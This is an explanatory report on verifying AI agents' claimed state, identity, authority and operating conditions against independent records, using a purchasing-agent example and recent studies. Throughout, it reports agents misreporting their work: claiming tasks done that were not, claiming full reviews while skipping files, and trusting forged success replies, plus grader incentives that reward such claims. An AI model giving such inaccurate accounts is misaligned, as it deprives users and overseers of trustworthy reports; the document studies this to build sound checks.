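# Checking an AI system's state, identity, authority and operating conditions against outside sources

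## What an external check is and what it compares

An external check compares something an AI system takes to be true with a source the system cannot alter. Companies now connect language models to tools that place orders, edit databases and send email. These actions depend on assumptions that may be false, such as that the last order went through, that the approval still stands, or that the database is the real one. Accountants, network engineers and security specialists compared reports with outside records long before AI agents existed, and much of the vocabulary here comes from them. AI agents bring their own difficulty because a model can confidently report that it finished work it never did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) uses the term *false success* for cases where an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the environment shows that it hasn't. On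 AppWorld, a test suite of everyday app tasks, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that give an explicit completion signal.

### The terms, and an example

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) divides any deployed agent into a model, a harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and credentials), an environment in which actions take effect, and a user or institution that delegates authority. In this report, the *executing system* is the model and the harness, whose beliefs are being checked. Most of the facts they are checked against lie with the environment or the user or institution. For example, orders exist in the environment, and permission comes from whoever delegated the task.

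The *believed state* is what the executing system treats as true about the world, its task and itself. The term does not imply an inner life. A value in the model's working text, a memory file or a stored access token counts as believed because the system's next action depends on it. An *authoritative source* is the record or party that settles a given fact. An *external check* is a comparison of the believed state with an authoritative source, made by something the executing system cannot alter. Zhu and Cai present verification as a function of the harness. The definition here is stricter, because a verifier inside the harness qualifies only if the rest of the executing system cannot change it.

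Suppose a purchasing agent is allowed to spend up to $5,000 per order for a buyer. It reports that it has ordered forty pump filters for $4,180, under order number 7731. Anyone who wants to rely on that report has to settle four separate questions.

| Question | Believed state | Authoritative source |
|---|---|---|
| State: is the order in the supplier's ledger? | Order 7731 went through: forty filters, $4,180 | The supplier's order ledger |
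| Identity: is this the enrolled agent and version? | It is the agent that the company enrolled, at the approved version | The company's register of agents and the issuer of their credentials |
| Authority: is the buyer's approval still in force? | It may spend up to $5,000 per order | The buyer, or the server that holds the buyer's approvals |
| Operating conditions: is this the live system under the assumed conditions? | It is connected to the live ordering system and runs on the expected software | The operator of the ordering system, and signed evidence of what the machine is running |

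A good answer to one question gives little information about the others. The order may be in the ledger even though the buyer withdrew approval an hour earlier. Or the right agent, with full approval, may have sent the order to a test copy of the supplier's site. *AgentDID* (2026), a design for authentication between agents, tests identity and current state in separate phases because a credential stays the same for long periods, while an agent's readiness and its grasp of the task change during the work.

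### One check from start to finish

If the company checks the state question, it must first state the belief precisely enough that it could be proved wrong. "I ordered the filters" is too vague; the belief needs a supplier, an order number, an item, a quantity, a price and a time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) requires more than that of any claim about an agent. Before anyone reads a record, the claim must name its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it doesn't specify these things.

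Next the checker locates the source and reads it. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built a verifier called Sauron that attaches to each claim a type of evidence and a locator, which is an address within the original source. A separate component then fetches the content at that address. In their running example, a user asks an assistant to track February spending and update a report on a house fund, and the assistant replies that it has done so. One claim under test is that the stored goal for the fund is $20,000, and its locator points to the budget entry where that number should be. For order 7731, the checker would query the supplier's ledger directly, with its own login, and ignore any confirmation that the agent has pasted into its report.

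Sauron then compares the claim with the evidence. If the claim is exact, it compares the values mechanically. For example, it confirms the claimed goal of $20,000 because the stored goal is the same. The saved report gives an Amazon total of $1,147, but the account data retrieved during the run gave $1,832.48, so the two fail the requirement to match. Claims that need reading, such as whether a passage blames the overspending on one-off purchases, go to a model that receives only the claim and the passage. Even when values agree, the check must make sure the record is from the right time. If the company bought forty filters from the same supplier last week, a loose query will return that order, and it will be wrongly counted as today's. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, prevents this error by requiring visible evidence that the agent made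 the change. It also checks that fields the agent had to leave alone still hold their old values.

The comparison yields a *verdict*. Write *b* for the believed value, *r* for the value read from the source and *C* for the comparison rule, fixed beforehand. The verdict is

- match, if the checker obtained *r*, *r* covers the fact in question, and *C*(*b*, *r*) holds;
- mismatch, if the checker obtained *r*, *r* covers the fact, and *C*(*b*, *r*) fails;
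- undetermined, in every other case.

The names of the three verdicts vary. Zhao uses "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable", while the verifier in *AgentBetta* (2026), a framework for configuring small agents, returns "pass", "fail" or "indeterminate" together with its evidence. Zhao also proves that the third verdict is unavoidable. If two possible histories leave identical records but the claim is true in only one of them, a rule that reads only those records must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" in the other.

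Missing entries are the hard case in practice. Zhao gives a teaching example, with invented records, of an agent that emails documents and needs an approved grant for each email. One email has no grant on record, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable, because a grant missing from the surviving records may still have existed. Another email has no grant in a log known to be complete, so the verdict is a violation. Likewise, order 7731's absence from the ledger is a mismatch only if the ledger should by now contain every order the supplier has accepted. Sauron has no undecidable verdict, and when its budget runs out, it marks the open criteria as unmet. This is tolerable in a grading tool, but it hides the difference between an order known to have failed and one that could not be looked up.

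The difference between a mismatch and an undetermined verdict matters in the last step, when the agent responds. After a mismatch, the agent may place the order again. After an undetermined verdict, placing it again may duplicate the first order and buy eighty filters. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains that what looks like a crash at the other end may be only a lost or delayed acknowledgement, in which case the retry is a duplicate that only the application can detect.

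Who decides how to respond to a verdict is a separate design choice. *TRACE* (2026), a system that fills in product catalogues, separates the verdict from the rule that acts on it, so its operators can tighten the rule without redefining the verdicts. Its published rule blocks failed values and sends uncertain ones to review, but it writes values marked "unverified" into the catalogue along with those that passed. A retailer might accept that for a kettle's colour, but few buyers would accept it for a payment. A component also has to enforce the rule. *VReAct* (2026) includes enforcement in its definition of verification, so the controller enforces the verdict and the model cannot treat it as advice. The *enforcement point* is the component that allows or refuses an action at the resource the action would change.

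### Why a source is authoritative for one fact and not another

The *Authoritative Source* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), written for checking people's identity documents, defines such a source as one that has access to accurate information from an issuing source, or holds verified copies of it. Under the same entry, an agency often decides by policy, in advance, which sources qualify. NIST's *Issuing Source* entry defines an issuing source as the authority responsible for generating the data. Both principles apply to AI agents. A source's authority comes from its connection to the origin of a fact, and somebody has to assign that authority before the check, because a party that may choose its source afterwards can choose one that agrees with its claim.

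The supplier's ledger settles whether the supplier accepted order 7731, because the supplier ships and invoices from it. It is much weaker evidence of whether the filters reached the warehouse, and no evidence of whether the buyer approved the purchase. An approval exists only as the buyer's decision, so the buyer's record of it is close to being the approval itself.

Zhao's email case shows how easily a record of one fact can be mistaken for evidence of another. An agent emails an attachment to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the chat interface. The mail gateway's delivery log establishes that the email went out. The authorization server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no grant. The click record establishes only that the interface logged a click under someone's account. Anyone who treated it as approval would judge the email compliant when it had broken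 the policy.

*Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers for agent tasks, gives database evidence precedence over dialogue. When comparing the database before and after a run can show whether a requirement was met, nothing in the dialogue can overturn the result. In one test, the agent had to verify a customer but never made the verification call. The conversation might still mention a date of birth, but the database held no new verification record, so the verifier rejected the run. The final database state could not show that the agent had looked up the customer's transactions, so the same verifier used the log of the agent's steps to confirm it.

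Papers disagree about whether a verifier should rely on the screen or the stored record. *Task-State Governance* has its verifier read fresh screenshots. *StateAct* (2026), a design for agents that use a computer over long tasks, gives the saved file or the application's own store priority over the interface. Two cases in *VeriCUA* (2026) support using the store. In one, an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video, and two rival judges passed the run even though the media store showed the error. In the other, the same judges failed a run that the playback database showed to be correct. Two selected cases do not settle the question, but a screen is only a display of the record, and a verifier checking an order worth $4,180 can usually read the ledger directly.

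### What "outside" requires

A source is outside the executing system only if its data has a separate origin, someone else controls the check, and the executing system cannot write the answer. A source that is authoritative in name can fail to meet these conditions.

Separate data comes first because its absence is hard to notice. If the buyer's dashboard copies order status from the agent's reports, checking a report against the dashboard only compares the agent's reports with themselves. *StateAct* guards against this with a gate that runs when an agent declares a task finished. The gate receives only the original instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's messages or reasons, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Auditors have long had similar rules. Under *AS 1105*, the evidence standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public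 companies, information from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than information from inside the company, and asking company staff is never enough by itself. When the company hands over a document it received from outside, much as a purchasing agent does when it forwards an order confirmation, the auditor must test whether the company modified it or test the controls that would have prevented that.

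Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks in *Hearsay* and found that none had separate control over the record of a run, because only the harness writes it. They then added a hash chain to one harness, in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the previous entry so that later edits show, and made the harness write false records in 28 runs. The chain verified all 28 times because it detects only later changes, and these records were false when written. In another test, a ledger kept outside the harness reported 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. That ledger covers the traffic between the harness and the model and the processes that the harness starts. It could help establish that the purchasing agent sent an order, but only the supplier can establish that the order was accepted.

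The ban on write access needs a qualification, because the purchasing agent's job is to cause entries in the supplier's ledger. The agent may place an order through the supplier's ordinary interface, and the supplier's software then writes the entry. The agent must not be able to create or edit an entry without placing an order. Zhao's model makes the same distinction. An independent writer accurately records what passes through it, and the audited party can neither alter nor forge the result. The model assumes that the writer is accurate, and the section "When the source is wrong, unreachable or not independent" covers what happens when that assumption fails.

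Outside evidence can help a verifier judge an agent's work more accurately. Sanayei and colleagues ran five verifiers on 2,586 criteria that humans had already judged. They scored each verifier by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed failures and false alarms. With the strongest model they tried, a verifier that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65. One that compared snapshots of the environment scored 0.92, and Sauron, which had access to both the environment and the log of the run, scored 0.96. Access did not guarantee a high score, since another verifier with access to both scored only 0.52. The figures also come from Sauron's makers, who used tasks from their own company's collection.

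### Where the idea comes from

Saltzer, Reed and Clark were writing about networks, and their central example is a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, software may garble the file while copying it between buffers, a processor may briefly malfunction, the network may lose or change packets, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfect network would remove only one of these threats. In their solution, the program at B reads the finished copy back from its disk, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends it to A, which compares it with the checksum of the original. The program declares the transfer complete only if the two match.

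This is the *end-to-end argument* that only the application at the endpoints has the information needed to implement such a function completely and correctly, and that lower-level safeguards are useful mainly for speed. In the paper's example from M.I.T., a checksum protected every hop between gateways, so programmers assumed their files were safe. But one gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally, where no checksum applied. This corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings. Saltzer and colleagues make the same point about delivery receipts. A receipt shows that a message reached the other computer, but the sender wants to know whether the application there acted on it. The purchasing agent gets this kind of receipt when the supplier's web server returns a success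 code.

*Zero trust*, the second ancestor, involves checks made before an action. Older corporate networks checked users at the perimeter and largely trusted them once inside. The Jericho Forum, which publicised the weakness of this arrangement in 2004, argued against trust based on network location. John Kindervag later coined the name "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. NIST's version, set out in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), assumes that an attacker is already on the network. A policy engine decides on each access request using the requester's identity and permissions, the condition of the device, and circumstances such as time and reported attacks. An enforcement point in front of the resource then opens or closes the connection. The components that decide communicate over a separate channel from the one that carries application data.

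That design covers identity, authority and operating conditions. It does not cover state, because the policy engine can admit the purchasing agent to the supplier's system without checking afterwards that order 7731 is there. The check described in the end-to-end argument does cover state, but by itself it would confirm the order whether the enrolled agent or an impostor had placed it.

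## Why systems that check only themselves drift

Careful notes may be enough for an agent to complete a short task without consulting an outside source. Over a long task, small errors add up, and the agent can't detect them from its notes alone. Sailors face the same problem in navigation, and the same arithmetic applies almost unchanged.

### Dead reckoning

*Dead reckoning* is the practice of estimating a ship's position from its last known position, its speed, its heading and the time that has passed. Each estimate starts from the previous one, so it inherits the previous error and adds some of its own. Suppose the ship moves along a line and every step adds an independent error with an average of zero and a variance of *Q*. (Variance here is the average squared error, and its square root is the size of a typical error.) If *P*(*t*) is the variance after *t* steps from a known starting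 point, then

*P*(*t*) = *P*(*t* − 1) + *Q* = *tQ*.

With *Q* = 1, the variance reaches 100 after 100 steps, so the typical error is 10. Independent errors partly cancel, but a constant bias keeps adding up, so a faulty compass that adds only 0.1 per step in the same direction also puts the estimate 10 units out after 100 steps.

Now suppose the navigator takes an outside fix at every step, for instance by sighting a lighthouse, and the fix has an error variance *R*. If the estimate has variance *M* just before the fix, the best weighted average of the two has variance *MR*/(*M* + *R*). The next step adds *Q* again, so *M* settles at the value where *M* = *MR*/(*M* + *R*) + *Q*. Multiplying out gives *M*² − *QM* − *QR* = 0, and the positive root is

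*M* = (*Q* + √(*Q*² + 4*QR*)) / 2.

For *Q* = 1 and *R* = 4, the variance settles at 2.56 before each fix and 1.56 after it. This is the steady state of a one-dimensional Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a moving estimate with noisy measurements. Each fix has a variance of 4, so it is less accurate than the estimate it corrects, but it still keeps the error bounded because its error is independent of the error that has built up on board. The error stays bounded even with a fix only at every tenth step, when the variance climbs to about 13.1 before each fix and drops to 3.1 after it. Fixes also limit the bias from the faulty compass, which levels off at about 0.26 with a fix at every step.

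The navigator can't get this effect from the ship's log alone. Adding up the speeds and headings again may catch an arithmetic mistake, but the log has no entry for the current that pushed the ship sideways. An agent's memory has the same weakness. Suppose the purchasing agent tracks a monthly budget by subtracting each order it has recorded as placed from the opening figure. If the supplier rejects one order, or a colleague places another, the figure stays wrong however accurately the agent subtracts later orders. The agent could correct it by reading the supplier's ledger, much as the navigator corrects the ship's estimated position by sighting the lighthouse.

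### Slips that stay in the total

The variance formula suits small, continuous errors. Agents also make discrete mistakes, such as skipping an item. If each step has an independent probability *q* of an undetected mistake, the probability of at least one in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. At 1% per step, the probability over 200 steps is about 87%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to show that a model with step accuracy *p* can complete a task of up to about ln *s* / ln *p* steps with probability *s*. The model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects a mistake.

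Their experiment, which resembles dead reckoning, shows that accuracy does not stay constant. The model receives a dictionary in which common five-letter words stand for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, it is given a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

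Sinha and colleagues investigated why accuracy fell by rewriting the chat history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still below its starting level, which they attributed to the length of the context. The more errors they inserted, the further it fell. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make others, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. For such a model, the 87% above would be too low, because its slip rate would start at 1% and then rise.

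Models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. The reasoning version of GPT-5 executed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, against 432 for the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models are now more than a year old, and current ones presumably go further. This lets an agent work longer between outside checks, but it doesn't remove an error that has already entered the total.

### Errors shared by the belief and its test

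Many agents are designed to test whether their beliefs fit together, but a comparison reveals only differences. Let *x* be the true value, *x* + *e* the agent's belief and *x* + *f* the value the agent tests it against. The test measures *e* − *f*. If both values come from the same misreading, *e* equals *f* and the result is zero, however large the error is.

Partly shared errors cause much the same problem. If *e* and *f* each have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, their difference has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). Suppose the errors are normally distributed with σ = 10, and an alarm goes off when the two values differ by more than 10. If the errors are independent, the alarm goes off about half the time. At a correlation of 0.9, it goes off about one time in forty, even though both values are typically just as wrong.

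Suppose the purchasing agent mistakes the supplier's "request received" for an acceptance and writes "order 7731 placed" in its notes. When it later checks whether the task is finished, it reads those notes, which match its belief because they contain the same mistake. An outside check can fail in the same way if one fault affects both the agent and the source (see "When the source is wrong, unreachable or not independent").

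*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes two ways these errors begin in long agent tasks. In a false transition, the agent believes that a command worked when it did not, and in a missed transition, it fails to notice that something has changed. One undetected early mismatch can lead to a series of invalid actions, and recovery gets harder the longer the agent goes without observing the environment again.

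Fresh observations help only if the agent uses them. In *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026), an agent that is overconfident in a wrong belief keeps choosing actions that fit it, even after observations have contradicted it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses the term *state drift* for cases where the current fact is in the model's context but the agent acts on an older version. More reasoning did not clearly help. On 50 questions from LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 84% to 76% with reasoning switched on, a drop that could easily be chance in so small a sample. Keeping an explicit record of the current state did help.

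Some designs therefore track beliefs in a more structured way. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) moves this work from the language model to a Bayesian filter. The filter computes *b*(*s*), the probability that the world is in state *s* given everything observed so far, and the model chooses its actions using only *b*(*s*). *Beyond Memory* (2026) lets the model write its own beliefs, then checks that each update is internally consistent and supported by the record of the interaction. Consistency was not enough, because an agent with consistent beliefs may still keep acting without getting closer to its goal.

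Both designs aim to make better use of the observations an agent already has. The filter and the validator belong to the executing system, so neither is an external check. Without new observations, the filter can only project its probabilities forward using its model of the world, much as the navigator projects a position from speed and heading.

### When a model can correct itself

In an influential early paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can find their own mistakes without outside feedback. They had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two.

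Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues traced some of these gains to using the correct answers to stop the loop as soon as the model was right. With that help, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. The answer key served as an outside check, and much of its value came from keeping the model from changing answers that were already correct. Debate among several copies of a model was a poor substitute. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

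A second pass improves accuracy when it turns more wrong answers right than right answers wrong. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, measured both kinds of change in newer models, and their results are considerably more favorable to self-correction. Pooled across models, a second pass helped on every benchmark. It helped most on SAT, a puzzle in which the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. There it removed about 66% of the errors on average.

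Claude Haiku 4.5's results depended heavily on the task. On SAT, its score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and it changed no correct answers to wrong ones. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, it changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell by half a point.

Finding a SAT solution is hard, but checking one only requires putting the values into the formula. The formula comes with the question, so a mistake in the answer does not carry over into the test. In the notation above, *f* depends little on *e*. Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy each kind of BBEH problem was to verify, and the kinds rated easier to verify gained more (rank correlation 0.65). Problems that needed more reasoning also gained more (0.54), so easy checking is probably only part of the explanation.

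By the same logic, the purchasing agent can safely check for itself that forty filters at $104.50 come to $4,180 and that this is below its $5,000 limit, because it already has all the information it needs. But it can't establish by reasoning alone that order 7731 is in the supplier's ledger.

Some failures of self-correction come more from habit than from lack of ability. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistake, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. He defined the *blind spot* as one minus the ratio of the model's accuracy after the error in its own reply to its accuracy after the error in the user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. A model with that blind spot that recovers from 80% of the mistakes in a user's message would recover from only about 28% of the same mistakes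 in its own reply.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui links the blind spot to training data, since the usual fine-tuning sets contain almost no examples of a writer noticing and correcting an error, while data generated by reasoning models contains many. This suggests that a short prompt can recover much of the lost ability. But Tsui inserted those mistakes himself, and many were easy to spot. He also collected errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, and asking the same model for another opinion would not supply it.

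### Reports of finished work

Whether an agent has finished its work usually depends on the environment, so the question is more like the missing order than the SAT puzzle. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a customer service simulation, by eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. A program labelled the failures by the wording of the closing message, and it classed 45% of the failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom as false success. Human reviewers agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels.

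The telecom figure stands out because a simulated user could independently verify the system's state in those tasks, while only the agent could change the records in the airline and retail tasks. An independent observer may well discourage false success, but the contrast does not prove it, and Advani treats the idea as a hypothesis. Telecom is the benchmark's only domain with such an observer, it produced just 15 false successes, and it may differ from the other two domains in ways unrelated to verification. The 75.8% rate found in the AppWorld part of the study is weak evidence about current systems because the agents there ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

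In tau2-bench, the share of failures that the agent reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasoned about why the requested action should have worked, then reported success without checking the database. Reasoning helped in Sinha's running sums, where every number was in the context, but in tau2-bench the missing fact was in the database, outside the context.

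A second model reading the transcript did little better. Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt and scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge exceeded 0.65, even when given the full task specification. The judges also rated admissions of failure as more likely to be failures than confident false claims of success, so the agent's wording misled them.

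A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. But half of its alarms were false, and it uses only text. In a preliminary test, rewriting honest closing messages in a confident style changed the result in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases.

Agents sometimes make claims that contradict evidence they already have. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review collections of files that fitted within each model's context window. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had appeared in the agent's context. By that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs,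 the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that had touched every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to delegate work to subagents raised the number of complete reviews. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

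Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible, because a grader that sees only the final report cannot tell a finished review from a claimed one and may mark down an honest admission that the work is unfinished. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, but its later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The benchmark has only five scenarios, all designed to demand thorough reading, so the rates should not be taken as typical of agent work in general.

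Evidence from ordinary development work is less extreme but still worrying. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) annotated 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. Of the 339 claims they studied that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved.

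Many such claims accompany work that the agent really did. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy, so the requested change never reached the pull request. Another agent reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy status belonged to an older commit and the new version had not started. Neither the passing tests nor the older version's health established what the agents claimed.

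Yang and colleagues then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the record of the run. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims. The same model found 60% when it was given the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Both figures look much better than those of Advani's judges, although the models, tasks and measures differ. Checking each claim against the records evidently helps, but it cannot settle what the records leave out. The researchers had to leave 56 of the withdrawn claims unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work.

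### How well agents judge their own results

Finishing a task and recognising that it is finished are separate abilities. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated houses with only a first-person camera view and no signal that an action had worked. Each agent had to end by reporting the result. Doubao-Seed-1.8 achieved the required state in 40.4% of episodes and InternVL3.5-38B in 39.9%, but Doubao both achieved it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of episodes, compared with 17.4% for InternVL. When the researchers added feedback about individual actions, agents completed more tasks, but reporting improved only in models whose reports already reflected the state of the world.

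The best recent result comes from *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, with three attempts at each. A hidden verifier checks the physical outcome and never reports back to the agent. GPT-6 Astra, running in OpenAI's Codex command-line tool, ended 68 of 75 attempts with a correct judgement of its own outcome. In the other seven, it falsely claimed success three times, reported one success as a failure, and reached a budget limit three times before making any claim.

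| Agent | Successful attempts | False success claims among failures | False claims among all success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 55 of 75 | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 3 of 57 (5.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5, reference harness | 37 of 75 | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 13 of 49 (26.5%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 34 of 75 | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |

This is real progress, but besides their notes, these agents had camera images, contact readings and feedback on the robot's movements, so they could observe much of what the verifier would judge. A purchasing agent that cannot read the supplier's ledger has no comparable evidence. The sample is also small, so three false claims in twenty failures are compatible with a true rate between about 5% and 36%.

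Astra's success claims were reliable partly because it usually succeeded. Suppose it succeeded in only a quarter of a set of harder tasks, but still claimed success after 98% of its successes and 15% of its failures. In 100 attempts, it would make about 25 true success claims and 11 false ones, so nearly a third of its success claims would be wrong. This assumes that the 15% rate would hold on harder tasks, which Lyu and colleagues did not test.

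## Comparing believed state with the record

An agent's claim that it has finished a task is usually based on a tool's reply. That reply is one of five versions of the same event, and any two can differ. The table shows all five for order 7731.

| Version | For order 7731 | How an error enters |
|---|---|---|
| Intended state | Forty pump filters on order for $4,180 | The agent misunderstands what the buyer wants |
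| Request sent | A message to the ordering system with an item code, quantity and price | The agent enters the wrong item code |
| Recorded state | The entry in the supplier's ledger | The ordering system drops the request or applies only part of it |
| Tool's reply | A success code and an order number | The server sends a success code without writing the entry, or the reply gets lost |
| Believed state | "Order 7731 placed" in the agent's notes | The agent reads "request received" as an acceptance |

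Comparing the believed state with the record shows whether the agent's report is true, but finding out whether the task is done requires comparing the intended state with the record. If an agent orders the wrong filters and accurately reports their item code, its report is true even though the task has failed. A company that checks only the report's accuracy will miss the failure.

### Why a reply is not proof

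*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes four ordinary reasons why a reply may differ from the record. The connection may time out after the server has processed an order. The server may apply only part of a compound action, such as accepting the order but losing the delivery address. Another process may have changed the record since the agent last read it, so a request that would have worked earlier now fails. Or the order may go through, but the next read still returns the old state.

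Unlike a timeout, a *silent failure* does not warn the agent that something is unsettled. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses the term for a response that has a success status but does not answer the request. Its tool, SilentGuard, can catch some silent failures in search results by checking that every returned record meets the search filter, that no record appears twice and that the length of the list equals the reported total. A reply to an order has no comparable list to check. For changes of this kind, the paper proposes, but does not test, a requirement that a later read return what the agent wrote.

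In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a website's reply is false. They built working copies of seven kinds of website, including a shop, an email service and a stockbroker, and ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on the normal site and once with a deliberate fault. In the fault they call fabricated success, software in front of the server intercepts the agent's request and, without passing it on, returns 200, the web's standard success code, with contents formatted like a real result. In some versions the page also displays "Saved". After a set number of interceptions, requests get through normally, so an agent that rereads the record and retries can still finish the task.

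In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the shop. It submitted the return, received the forged success response and declared the task finished at step 5. It never checked the order's status, which would have shown that no return existed. It completed the same task on the normal site.

In another case, Gemini received a forged reply and also read it carelessly. Its task was to sell one shareholding and buy another with the proceeds. The reply marked the order "pending", yet Gemini reported that it had sold all 92 shares when no sale had taken place.

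Six agents that read web pages as text failed 70% of the 504 runs with fabricated success. The fabrication did not cause all of those failures, since the same agents failed about 44% of all tasks on the normal sites. A narrower comparison suggests that it still had a large effect. Pass rates fell by 51.5 points where a silent failure was the only fault, compared with 4.8 points where the only fault was a set of decoy items. However, Yin and colleagues did not assign tasks to these groups at random.

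The agents already had standing instructions to verify that the task was complete before finishing, so the instruction alone did not produce a reliable check. All six ran on models from April 2026 or earlier, and newer models may check more often. But a harness can read the order page after every submission, which makes it much less important whether the model does.

### Writing the test

A useful test specifies what an action must have changed in the record and what must have stayed the same. The action passes if a comparison of the record before and after it shows every required change and the same value for every protected fact.

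Yin and colleagues turn this into a score. For each required change *p*, let *w*(*p*) be its weight and *c*(*p*) the share of it that the agent completed. For each protected fact *n* that the agent altered, let λ(*n*) be a penalty. Then

score = Σ *w*(*p*)*c*(*p*) / Σ *w*(*p*) − Σ λ(*n*),

with anything below 0 raised to 0. A run passes only if it scores 1 with no penalty. Protected facts can only lower the score, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit for leaving them alone.

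In one of Yin and colleagues' tasks, the agent must mark all five unread invoice emails as read and leave every other message alone. If it marks only four, it scores 0.8 and fails. If it marks all five and a newsletter, it also fails because it altered a protected message. A test that only checked whether five messages had changed would pass an agent that marked four invoices and the newsletter. Yin and colleagues avoid this by pairing each required change with a separate change in the record.

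For order 7731, the test might look like this:

- *Before the action*, the checker reads the account's existing orders, delivery address and payment details from the supplier.
- *Afterwards*, exactly one new order must exist, for forty of the right item at $4,180, with the reference number that the agent put in its request.
- *Unchanged* must be the earlier orders, the delivery address and the payment details.

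The first reading keeps the checker from counting an older order as today's success, an error *Task-State Governance* calls the no-op loophole. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents on business software, closes the loophole by running its validators both before the agent starts and after it stops.

Whether an existing state should count depends on the question. If the buyer only wants forty filters on order, an order that a colleague placed this morning meets that need, and the agent should not place another. But the colleague's order doesn't show that the agent placed one. A colleague may also place an identical order between the two readings, so the agent needs the reference number to identify its own order.

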